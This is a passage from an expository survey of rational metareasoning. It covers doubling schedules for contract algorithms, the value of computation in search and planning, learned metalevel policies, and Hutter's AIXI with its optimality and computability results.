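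Russell and Subramanian built such a program with a construction that Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein published in 1991. It turns a contract algorithm, which needs its time limit in advance, into an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any time and gives better answers the longer it runs. The construction runs the contract algorithm repeatedly, doubling the time limit each time, and keeps the best answer so far. In the universal program, each run uses a program that is asymptotically bounded-optimal for a fixed deadline equal to that run's time limit. The first time limit is shorter than the running time of any useful program, so the sequence cannot miss a quick answer because its first run is too long.

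Suppose the runs last 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of time. They finish at times 1, 3, 7 and 15. *Contract Scheduling with Predictions* works out what happens if an interruption comes at time 14: the longest finished run has length 4, so the program has taken 14/4 = 3.5 times as long as it would have needed had it known the deadline and made only that run. In general, the worst moment is just before a run of length $2^{j+1}$ would finish, at time $2^{j+2} - 1$. The longest finished run then has length $2^j$, and the ratio is

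$$\frac{2^{j+2} - 1}{2^j} < 4$$

About half of the time has gone to the unfinished run, a quarter to runs shorter than the best finished one, and only the remaining quarter to the run that produced the answer.

A machine four times faster makes up for this loss. After $t$ seconds, it has always finished a run that would have taken at least $t$ seconds on the original machine, so its answer is at least as good as any a rival could have reached on the original machine in $t$ seconds. If the component programs themselves need faster machines to match their rivals, the factors multiply. For example, if the components need up to twice the speed, the universal program needs eight times the speed. This calculation requires an upper limit on the speed the components need, and an infinite list of components might not have one.

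### The three procedures again

The menu from the previous section has $r_1$ (quality 0.2, 2 seconds), $r_2$ (0.5, 5 seconds) and $r_3$ (0.7, 7 seconds). For deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the best program runs nothing, $r_1$, $r_1$ and $r_3$, respectively. The universal program runs these four programs in order.

On a machine four times faster, $r_1$ takes 0.5 seconds and $r_3$ takes 1.75 seconds. The universal program therefore reaches quality 0.2 at 0.5 seconds, repeats $r_1$ without benefit until 1 second, and reaches quality 0.7 at 2.75 seconds. Russell and Subramanian compare this with running $r_1$ and then $r_2$ on the original machine, one of the best programs there when the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds. That program reaches quality 0.2 at 2 seconds and 0.5 at 7 seconds, so the universal program's answer is always at least as good.

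This menu requires less than a fourfold speed-up. The hardest program to match is $r_2$, which gives an answer of quality 0.5 at 5 seconds. At the original speed, the universal program would match it by 11 seconds, when it finishes $r_3$. A machine 2.2 times faster (11 divided by 5) is therefore enough to match every program on the menu at every moment.

The definition gives the universal program a better machine than its rivals. A designer with only one machine would want to know how much universality costs on the same hardware. For the deadline spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, the expected values are:

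| Machine | Universal program | Best program for this deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Four times faster | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The universal program loses more than a third of the available value on the slow machine, where $r_3$ usually finishes too late, but only about 4% on the fast one, which has time to spare. Skipping the pointless second run of $r_1$ would raise the program's value to 0.21 on the slow machine and eliminate the loss on the fast one.

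Russell and Subramanian also built a universal program for their simulated mail sorter. At every arrival rate they tried, this program, running on a chip four times faster, sorted more letters and did so more accurately than the tailored sequence of networks did on the original chip. This result agrees with the theorem, but it does not show how the two would compare on the same chip.

### When should it stop?

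The universal program still needs a rule for when to act. If a signal marks the deadline, the program gives its best answer at that point. With a running cost, such as a taxi fare, there is no signal, and the best time to stop depends on how high the cost is.

Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving the universal program an aspiration level, which is the quality that the best program for the given time penalty would achieve. The universal program stops as soon as one of its runs reaches that level. If each second lowers the score by 0.05, the best program on the original machine is $r_3$, so the aspiration level is 0.7. On the faster machine, the universal program reaches this level at 2.75 seconds and scores 0.7 − 0.05 × 2.75 ≈ 0.56, compared with 0.35 for $r_3$ on the original machine.

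This resembles Simon's satisficing, except that the threshold comes from a calculation about the best program. In this case the program is universal only if the designer has that calculation for each cost the agent may face.

### Can any schedule beat a factor of 4?

Doubling is the best choice among schedules that multiply the time limit by a fixed number. If each run is $b$ times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches $b^2/(b-1)$, which is 4 for $b = 2$ but 4.5 for both $b = 1.5$ and $b = 3$. Shorter steps waste time on too many small runs, while longer steps risk wasting more time on a run that the deadline cuts off. In 1999 Zilberstein, François Charpillet and Philippe Chassaing proved that no sequence of run lengths does better than 4 on a single processor.

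More processors make a lower ratio possible. In 2002 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues found the best schedules for $m$ processors working in parallel, each running its own contracts. The ratio is

$$\frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m}$$

which gives 4 for one processor, about 2.6 for two and about 1.9 for four. Four processors therefore do not remove the loss completely, as one processor of four times the speed would, because no single run gets any faster. Having several problems to work on makes matters worse. If the interruption may demand an answer to either of two problems, the best ratio on one processor rises from 4 to 6.75.

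The lower limit of 4 also assumes that the interruption is final and comes without warning. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms with Soft Deadlines* relaxes the first assumption, on the grounds that practitioners face flexible deadlines at least as often as strict ones. After an interruption at time $t$, the program gets an extra window, up to a fixed multiple of $t$, to finish its current run or start another. In the example above, one extra unit of time at 14 would let the run of length 8 finish, doubling the length of the longest completed run. The paper derives the best schedules for every such window.

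Advance information can also help, as the earlier results on predicted deadlines showed. *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (2021) studies hints that have a fixed number of bits and may be wrong. For example, a three-bit hint can pick out one of eight schedules prepared in advance. The paper finds the best possible trade-offs between performance when the hint is correct and performance when an adversary has chosen it. It also connects scheduling to other problems with the same structure, such as online bidding, in which a player makes rising bids until one reaches an unknown threshold and pays for all of them.

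### Combining modules

Real agents usually consist of several parts. A delivery robot might have a vision module that maps its surroundings and a planner that uses the map to find a route. If both are anytime algorithms, the designer must decide how to divide the available time between them.

Suppose the quality of the robot's behaviour is the accuracy of the map multiplied by the quality of the planning, and that the modules improve with time as follows:

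| Time given to the module (seconds) | Map accuracy | Planning quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With six seconds in total, the best split in whole seconds is three for each module, which gives 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. With three seconds, the best split is one for vision and two for planning, which gives 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30.

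The division of time among the modules depends on the total time available, so the combined system is a contract algorithm even though each module is an anytime algorithm. If the robot divides its time for a six-second deadline but has to act after three, it has a good map but no route. Repeating the whole process with doubling time limits makes the combined system interruptible, though as usual it then needs a machine four times faster to do as well. Russell and Subramanian point out that the result is universal only relative to other combinations of the same modules, so a robot with a different planner might do better.

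Zilberstein and Russell showed in 1993 that the work of finding the best division of time among modules can grow only in proportion to the number of modules, even though the number of possible divisions multiplies with each one added. This holds if the system forms a tree, where each module's output goes to only one other module, and each module takes input from a limited number of others. A designer can start with the modules that need no input from others, find the best quality that each branch can reach in each amount of time, and combine the branches step by step. This method is harder to apply when a planner and an obstacle detector share one map, because time spent on the map benefits both.

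Zilberstein and Russell applied the approach to a simulated mobile robot that had to divide its time between sensing and path planning. Russell and Subramanian hoped it would let designers of larger agents choose how to connect the modules and leave the division of time to a separate calculation. That calculation requires knowing how the quality of each module's output improves with time and how a planner performs when its map is poor.

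### Where the guarantee begins

The main objection to asymptotic guarantees is that the threshold $n_0$ may be larger than any problem an agent will meet, because the definition requires only that a threshold exist.

A result from October 2026 is an extreme example. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether $n$ variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause specifies values for up to three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its specified value. Exhaustive search tries all $2^n$ assignments. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c$ above zero.

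AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows in proportion to $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also presents an algorithm that, for every positive $c$, is faster than $2^{cn}$ once $n$ is large enough.

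But the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the OpenAI algorithm with the best bound performs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input that large. Exhaustive search is not asymptotically bounded-optimal for 3-SAT, because its running time grows faster than that of OpenAI's algorithm and no constant speed-up can make up for the difference. Yet OpenAI's algorithm is also an exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer.

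Fixed deadlines cause a different problem for the worst-case definition. Suppose an agent must sort $n$ items within one second and earns nothing if it is late. Above some size, no program on the machine can finish in time, so every program scores zero. A program that never does anything then satisfies the definition, with $n_0$ set at that size. The average-case version excludes this program if some of the problems are small enough to solve, because another program that solves them earns more than zero.

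Neither difficulty affects the factor of 4, which comes from adding up running times and applies to problems of any size. The doubtful constants belong to the component programs and can be much larger, as in some of Hutter's constructions. A designer who has measured how good each component is at each running time, as in the mail sorter, can use the doubling schedule without relying on an unknown threshold.

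## How can an agent tell whether more thinking is worth its cost?

The doubling schedule sets the length of every run in advance. An agent can instead decide how long to think as it goes, stopping early when one option is clearly best and continuing when the choice is close and important. To do this, it needs an estimate of how much another computation would improve its choice.

### The value of a computation

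Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A is worth 0.5 for certain. Option B is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.4. If the agent acts without thinking further, it takes A and gets 0.5.

Suppose a computation would reveal what B is worth. With probability 0.4 the agent finds that B is worth 1 and takes it, and with probability 0.6 it finds that B is worth nothing and takes A. The expected result is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is 0.2 more than the agent would get by taking A without computing. The computation is therefore worth performing if it costs less than 0.2. The value of computation is this improvement minus the cost, both measured in the same units of utility.

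The whole gain comes from the case where the agent changes its mind. If B could only be worth 0.1 or 0.45, finding out which would be useless, because the agent would choose A either way.

An agent that investigates whatever it is most uncertain about can waste time. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that the most informative computation can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the most valuable one. Suppose an agent must guess whether each of two statements is true. The first is as likely to be true as false, and a wrong guess loses 0.02. The second is true with probability 0.1, and a wrong guess loses 1. Checking the first yields about twice as many bits of information, but it prevents an average loss of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the second.

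### Looking one step ahead

The exact value of a computation depends on everything the agent might compute afterwards. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, avoided this complication by valuing each computation as if it were the last one before the agent acts. If $\mu_i$ is the agent's current estimate of what option $i$ is worth, and $\mu_i'$ is its estimate after computation $c$, the one-step value is

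$$\mathrm{VOC}_1(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i'\big] - \max_i \mu_i - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

In the example above, the one-step value is 0.7 − 0.5 minus the cost. The agent performs the computation with the highest one-step value, updates its estimates and repeats until no computation has a positive value.

Russell and Wefald used this estimate to control a program that played the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula to judge positions, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

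But Russell and Wefald also showed that the one-step assumption fails in general. Suppose option A is still worth 0.5, but B is now worth 1 only if two independent conditions both hold, each with probability 0.4. The agent can check each condition at a cost of 0.02. B's expected value starts at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and rises to 0.4 if one check finds that its condition holds, which is still less than A's value. No single check can change the agent's choice, so an agent using the one-step estimate stops immediately.

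A better plan is to check one condition and, if it holds, check the other. Both hold with probability 0.16, and the agent then gains 0.5 by switching to B, so the average gain is 0.08. The agent always runs the first check and runs the second 40% of the time, so the average cost is 0.028. The plan is therefore worth 0.052, although neither check is worth anything alone.

### Computations as actions

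*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) describes the full problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a task with many steps. The agent chooses an action in each state, and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on that state and action. The states are usually situations in the world, but in the metalevel version a state is what the agent has learned from its computations so far. The actions are to perform another computation or to stop. Each computation has a cost $c$ and leads to a new state. The reward for stopping is the expected value of the option that now looks best. The best policy for this process is therefore the best way to decide which computations to perform and when to stop.

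In one example, an option succeeds at an unknown rate, with every rate equally likely at the start, and each computation simulates the option once. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the agent estimates the rate at $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, so those two counts describe its whole state. Suppose the only alternative is certain to be worth 0.5. The first simulation moves the estimate from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses the option if the simulation succeeded and the alternative if it failed, which earns 0.583 on average, compared with 0.5 without simulating. The simulation is therefore worth performing if it costs less than 0.083.

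Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy's average number of computations before stopping is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If complete knowledge would improve the decision by 0.2 and each computation costs 0.01, the best policy performs at most 20 computations on average.

There may still be no upper limit on the number of simulations in a single run. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Simulated successes and failures of the second option cancel out, so after five successes and five failures the agent knows no more than when it began. If simulating was worth its cost at the start, it still is. The agent eventually stops with probability 1, but on an unlucky run the total cost of its simulations may exceed the value of the decision.

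Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule calls for more computation, so does the best policy, so the rule may stop too early but never too late. They also proved that stopping is best if the rule would stop now and in every state the agent could reach by computing further. For the option with the unknown rate and an alternative worth 0.5, this means that the best policy runs at most 22 simulations when each reduces utility by 0.01. This second result does not apply to the example with two conditions, because after one successful check the one-step rule would call for the other.

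Hay and colleagues also proposed a compromise called the blinkered policy. It allows for any number of further computations but assumes they will all be about the same option. It solves the example with two conditions, since both checks are about B. In tests with 25 options, it did much better than the one-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single simulation could change the choice.

### Why simulations are not bets

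Choosing what to compute looks like a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts and must balance playing the one that seems best against trying the others. UCT, a method Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, uses a bandit rule to decide which moves a game-playing program should simulate. The rule favours moves that have done well so far and adds a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried.

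Hay and colleagues argue that the bandit problem is the wrong model for choosing what to simulate. A gambler who plays a bad machine loses money, but simulating a bad move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit rules are designed to limit the gambler's losses, so they avoid options that look poor, even when another simulation might show that one of them is best. They also have no rule for when to stop, because they are designed for a gambler who keeps playing.

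Choosing computations also differs from a standard type of bandit problem, in which the gambler can give each machine a score that depends only on its own record and always play the machine with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that no such scores exist in general for computations. In their example, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. Finding out either value reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. The agent already knows the value of a third option. If that value is 0, the agent should investigate the first option before the second. If it is 1, the agent should start with the second, even though the first two options are unchanged.

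They tested their approach in Go by modifying Pachi, a strong open-source program. At the current position, the modified program chose which move to simulate by estimating the value of the information. It used UCT for later moves in each simulated game, because the theory did not cover them. When further simulations seemed to have too little value, it stopped and saved the unused ones for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small 9×9 board, it won 64% of its games against the UCT version. The advantage was greatest at intermediate numbers of simulations. The experiment does not separate the effect of choosing better simulations from the effect of stopping earlier.

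Tuisov derives UCT from the value of computation through a series of simplifications. These replace a simulation's effect on the final choice with its effect on the choice at each position along the way, then replace the expected improvement with an optimistic bound. The resulting rule takes little computation, but it ignores how far apart the options are at the top of the tree and whether a discovery deep in the tree could affect the final choice.

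Tuisov derives a similar result for A\*, a widely used method for finding the lowest-cost route to a goal. A\* extends the partial route with the lowest $g + h$, where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ is an estimate of the remaining cost. Weighted A\* uses $g + wh$, which gives the estimate more weight when $w$ is above 1. The result assumes that the agent already has one complete route and that each extension reveals the cost of the best route in that direction. If errors in the estimates also follow the same distribution everywhere and all extensions take the same amount of computation, the partial route with the lowest $g + wh$ also has the highest one-step value. Real extensions reveal much less, and many are useful only because of the further extensions they make possible. Tuisov's work is theoretical and does not test whether a better approximation would produce a better search program.

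### How hard is the exact problem?

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that three metareasoning problems are computationally hard. In one, an agent must divide a fixed amount of thinking time among several tasks, knowing exactly how each answer will improve with time. In their example, a newspaper company is planning overnight delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, it can save the most by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second, but with six hours, it should spend all six on the third. The extra hour changes the whole plan because some algorithms run for a long time before they produce any improvement.

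Dividing limited time among several tasks is an NP-complete problem because it includes the knapsack problem, in which you choose items to get the most value within a weight limit. But if each additional hour on a task always helps less than the one before, a simple method finds the best division quickly.

In another problem, the agent must choose one of several actions and has a limited budget for evaluating them before it chooses. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding which action to evaluate first is NP-hard, even if each action needs at most one evaluation step with two possible outcomes. This proof also uses the knapsack problem.

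The remaining problem is to identify the state of the world with a limited number of questions. It is NP-hard even if the state determines the answer to every question, because the agent must solve a covering problem in which it finds a few questions that together rule out every alternative. If the answers can be random, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. The proof uses a version of satisfiability in which variables chosen by the solver alternate with variables set at random.

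*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov, Kamar and Horvitz, studies an agent that at each step either runs its planning algorithm a little longer or takes the action its current plan recommends. They proved that finding the best way to alternate between the two is P-complete, so it can be solved in time that grows as a polynomial of the problem's size. This is compatible with Conitzer and Sandholm's results, despite appearing to contradict them, because Lin and his colleagues measure size by listing every state of the world and, in effect, every stage the planning algorithm goes through. Conitzer and Sandholm's problems have short descriptions but can involve an enormous number of possible states of belief.

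Lin and his co-authors still consider exact metareasoning impractical. It takes longer than solving the original planning problem, and setting it up may require running the planning algorithm to the end, when the agent no longer needs to decide whether to run it. It also requires knowing in advance how the algorithm will progress, and it leads back to the regress.

None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Conitzer and Sandholm's results rule out polynomial-time methods under the weaker assumption that P and NP are different. The algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic that refuted the hypothesis do not solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The P-completeness result needs neither assumption.

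### Learning what to compute

An agent can avoid solving this problem during each decision by learning a metalevel policy beforehand. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its method with an official who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a badly hit city costs 20. The official can run slow weather simulations, each of which predicts whether one city will suffer serious damage.

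The one-step estimate fails at the outset. Each city starts with a 10% chance of serious damage, so staying has an expected cost of 2 and the official should evacuate, which costs 1. If one simulation predicts no damage, the chance falls to 5% and the expected cost of staying falls to 1, the same as evacuating. If two simulations both predict no damage, the expected cost of staying falls to 0.67. Running two simulations therefore saves about 0.29 on average, even though running only one saves nothing.

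Callaway and colleagues use the fact that the true benefit of thinking further lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate: the benefit of one computation and the benefit of perfect information. They estimate the value of a computation as

$$w_1\,\mathrm{VOI}_1 + w_2\,\mathrm{VPI} + w_3\,\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}} - w_4\,\mathrm{cost}$$

where $\mathrm{VOI}_1$ is the one-step benefit before costs, $\mathrm{VPI}$ is the benefit of knowing everything, and $\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}$ is the benefit of knowing everything relevant to that computation. The first three weights add up to 1. The system finds good weights by trying different ones on thousands of simulated problems before it is put to use.

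In the example with two conditions, the one-step benefit of a check is 0 and the benefit of perfect information is 0.08. If the agent averages the two to get 0.04 and subtracts the cost of 0.02 once, it estimates a net benefit of 0.02, so it performs the check.

The learned policy was compared with the best possible policy on problems small enough to solve exactly. When choosing among two to five options with unknown success rates, it achieved 99.1% of the best possible score. It scored 0.654, compared with 0.60 for the one-step rule and 0.20 for thinking as long as possible. The blinkered policy scored slightly higher, at 0.656, but its original form does not apply to planning several steps ahead. On small planning problems, the learned policy achieved 98.4% of the best possible score.

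These scores leave out the time the agent spends choosing computations. Callaway and colleagues included it in the tornado test, where the official had 24 hours to assess 10 or 30 cities. Choosing a simulation took a few milliseconds, but they counted it as 3.6 seconds to be cautious. The learned policy lost at most one simulation as a result, and it made better evacuation decisions than a policy that spread simulations evenly among the cities. But each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours, so almost any time spent choosing between them would have been worthwhile. The researchers expect the method to be most useful when computations use a lot of resources and the agent faces similar problems repeatedly, since training also takes time. They also assume that the agent has an exact model of how its computations change its beliefs.

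Recent systems learn similar rules inside neural networks. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a planner that predicts the results of possible actions and can refine each prediction up to four times. A small part of the network decides whether to refine again, and it is trained on how much each refinement reduced the prediction error. Error reduction is a proxy for the value of computation, since a more accurate prediction may not change the planner's choice. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) applies metareasoning to agents built on language models.

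### Do people plan this way?

Resource rationality predicts that people's planning should resemble the best metalevel policy for the task. Several of the same researchers tested this in experiments published in 2022. Participants moved a spider three steps through a web, collecting or losing points at each stop. Before moving, they could click on a stop to reveal its hidden points, but each click meant a three-second wait. The clicks made the steps of planning visible, and the researchers could calculate the best clicking policy for any given cost per click.

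On average, participants earned 0.92 points less than the best policy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have. They usually explored the route that looked most promising so far, as the best policy did in this web.

A simple habit could explain that result, so the researchers changed where the large gains and losses were. The best policy compared first stops across routes when the large amounts came at the first stop, and followed one route to the end before starting another when they came at the last. Participants changed their planning in the same direction. When they could click anywhere and the largest amounts were at the ends of the routes, they tended to look there first and work backwards.

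Participants also differed from the best policy in consistent ways. In a web where the order of inspection made little difference, they still preferred to explore forwards from the start. They checked a stop after the one leading to it 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best policy. They were less sensitive than the best policy to how far the leading route was ahead of the next best. In one version of the task, a simple rule of exploring the most promising route and stopping once it was far enough ahead predicted their clicks better than the best policy did.

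The experiments are good evidence that people adapt their planning to the task. The evidence that they plan optimally is weaker, because the researchers estimated the cost of a click from each participant's behaviour. Clicking to reveal numbers may also differ from planning in the head.

### When the world does not wait

So far, thinking has carried a penalty but has not changed the agent's situation. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin and his co-authors also tested agents that drift while they think. The agent had to cross a 100-by-100 grid to reach a goal, and in some versions the wind moved it whenever it stopped to plan. The agent used a one-step estimate to decide whether to plan or move.

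The method worked very well when the agent stayed still while planning and its initial plan was poor. It helped little in a version where the wind almost everywhere blew away from the goal. There, the agent sometimes drifted into squares it had never considered, stopped to plan again, and drifted further. A near-optimal strategy in that version was to plan for one to three steps at the start and then keep moving. The agent did much better with added winds that could carry it back. Estimating the value of several steps of planning at once made performance worse because errors in the predictions accumulated.

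Satellites that take images on request face a similar choice, because time spent recalculating a schedule can mean missing the chance to take a picture. *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* (2026) gives each satellite a rule for deciding whether to recalculate its schedule when conditions change or keep the existing one.

An agent can sometimes also act while it is still planning. Suppose a robot has to serve dinner in 60 minutes and needs 20 minutes to plan the meal and 50 to cook it, including 15 at the start to boil water. If it finishes planning before it starts cooking, dinner will be 10 minutes late. If it boils the water while it plans, it can finish with 5 minutes to spare. But starting early commits the robot to a meal that needs boiling water, and it may then discover that the only meal it could have finished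 in time needed something else.

*A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a problem of dividing time among several possible plans. Carrying out the first action of one plan rules out every plan that starts differently. The paper finds the problem intractable in general but identifies special cases solvable in polynomial time.

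*Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner based on this work. The researchers found that the earlier model overestimated the chance that an unfinished plan would succeed. When an agent is only planning, this mistake wastes some computation, but an agent that acts on it may be unable to recover. Their planner therefore also estimates how much it would learn by searching a little longer before acting. When time was very short, it did better than a planner that had to complete its plan before acting.

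## What is AIXI, and in what sense is it optimal?

Research on metareasoning studies how an agent should spend limited computing time. Hutter instead asked what an agent with unlimited computing power should do in a world it knows nothing about. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) points out that unlimited power would make chess trivial but would not enable a machine to drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody has stated those problems precisely. AIXI is Hutter's proposal for stating them. It combines ordinary planning by expected reward with a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964.

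### Predicting with every program

Suppose we feed a universal Turing machine $U$ with random bits from coin flips and let it run them as a program. The Solomonoff prior of a string $x$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $|p|$ is the number of bits in program $p$. A particular 10-bit program comes up about once in a thousand tries and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so strings with short programs get most of the probability.

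We predict the next bit of a sequence by comparing the probabilities of its two continuations and guessing the more likely one. Suppose the sequence comes from a program of $K$ bits. Every wrong guess eliminates programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below $2^{-K}$, the weight of the correct program, so it can halve at most $K$ times. The predictor therefore makes at most $K$ errors, however long the sequence is. In 2001, Hutter proved a similar result for random sequences. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most $E$ plus a term that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{E}$.

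### Adding actions

An agent's environment responds to what the agent does. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a percept $e$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r$. AIXI considers every program $q$ that reads actions and prints percepts, and gives it a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length. At step $k$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

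The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the total weight of all programs that output the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_m$ given the actions $a_1,\dots,a_m$. This excludes programs that contradict what the agent has already seen. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until $m$, the last step of the agent's life. Each $\sum_e$ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each $\max_a$ represents the agent choosing the best action at that point, given what it has learned by then. Later versions allow an endless life by giving more distant rewards less weight.

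We can also write the weighted programs as a single mixture of environments $\nu$, some of which may be random:

$$\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu, \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$. After a history $h$, the weight of $\nu$ becomes $w_\nu\,\nu(h)/\xi(h)$, which is ordinary Bayesian updating. AIXI is the agent that plans optimally in $\xi$.

A mixture of three environments shows how this works. The agent presses a left or a right button at each step.

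| Environment | Program length | Share of the prior | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 4/7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 2/7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/7 | 0.5 | 0, and so does everything afterwards |

The shares are the weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, scaled to add to 1. If the agent lives for 10 steps and always presses left, it earns 5. If it presses right first, it finds out whether it is in B. In B it keeps pressing right and earns 10. Otherwise it returns to the left button, earning 4.5 in A and nothing in C. Its expected reward is 4/7 × 4.5 + 2/7 × 10 ≈ 5.4, so it should try the right button. If the agent lives for only four steps, the two plans are equally good, and if it lives for fewer, it should keep pressing left. AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore, because the expected reward already includes the benefit of information.

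### What is proved

Let $V_\nu^\pi$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. AIXI maximises the average of this value over all environments, weighted by its prior $w_\nu$, so no other policy earns more on average if the environment is drawn from that prior. This follows from the definition, and Hutter says AIXI may be regarded as optimal "by construction". *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI as the Bayes-optimal agent with respect to its prior. The result does not guarantee that AIXI will do well in any particular environment.

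Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same kind of average into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted to formalise an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where the sum covers all computable environments whose rewards add up to at most 1. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment, and not an especially simple one. A program that just keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher. AIXI has the highest possible score, but this is not independent evidence of its intelligence, since Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations.

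The measure also depends mostly on very simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score comes almost entirely from environments with a Kolmogorov complexity of 100 or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

Hutter wanted a stronger guarantee, that AIXI's average reward would approach the best possible in every environment, but no agent can achieve this. Suppose in one environment pressing left first leads to a reward of 1 forever and pressing right first leads to 0 forever, while in another the buttons are swapped. Whichever button an agent presses first, it gets 0 forever in one of the two environments.

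Hutter therefore proved that if some single policy eventually earns as much reward per step as possible in every environment of a class, then a Bayesian agent whose mixture contains only that class does too. The result covers bandit problems and many Markov decision processes in which the agent can always return to any state. It does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI's mixture also includes environments with traps.

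### How uncomputable is AIXI?

Neither AIXI nor the intelligence measure is computable, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls "the big crux". Leike and Hutter prove this for AIXI by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015).

No program can compute AIXI's actions. If one could, another program could use it to run an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever once it does anything else. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in AIXI's mixture. AIXI would receive no reward in it, and because AIXI's predictions about the results of its own actions become accurate over time, it would eventually expect a future reward of less than $w$. But the environment's weight would still be at least $w$, because every percept would have matched it, so AIXI should expect at least $w$ from doing something different.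 AIXI would then be choosing an action that is worse by its own calculation, which contradicts its definition.

Some uncomputable functions are harder to approximate than others. A function is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has. The program is in effect an anytime algorithm with no guarantee of speed. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to be a useful guide to practical research.

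Logicians call this level $\Delta_2$. It contains whatever a computer could work out if it could look up whether any ordinary program halts. At $\Delta_3$ the computer can look up the same fact about programs that have that first ability, and so on. Leike and Hutter found that the following levels are enough for AIXI:

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
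| Original definition, endless life | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |
| Recursive definition, endless life | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| Fixed lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |

Accepting a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best lowers the level because an exact agent has to recognise ties. If two actions look equally good to a thousand decimal places, a better approximation might still separate them, but an agent that accepts a small loss can pick either one.

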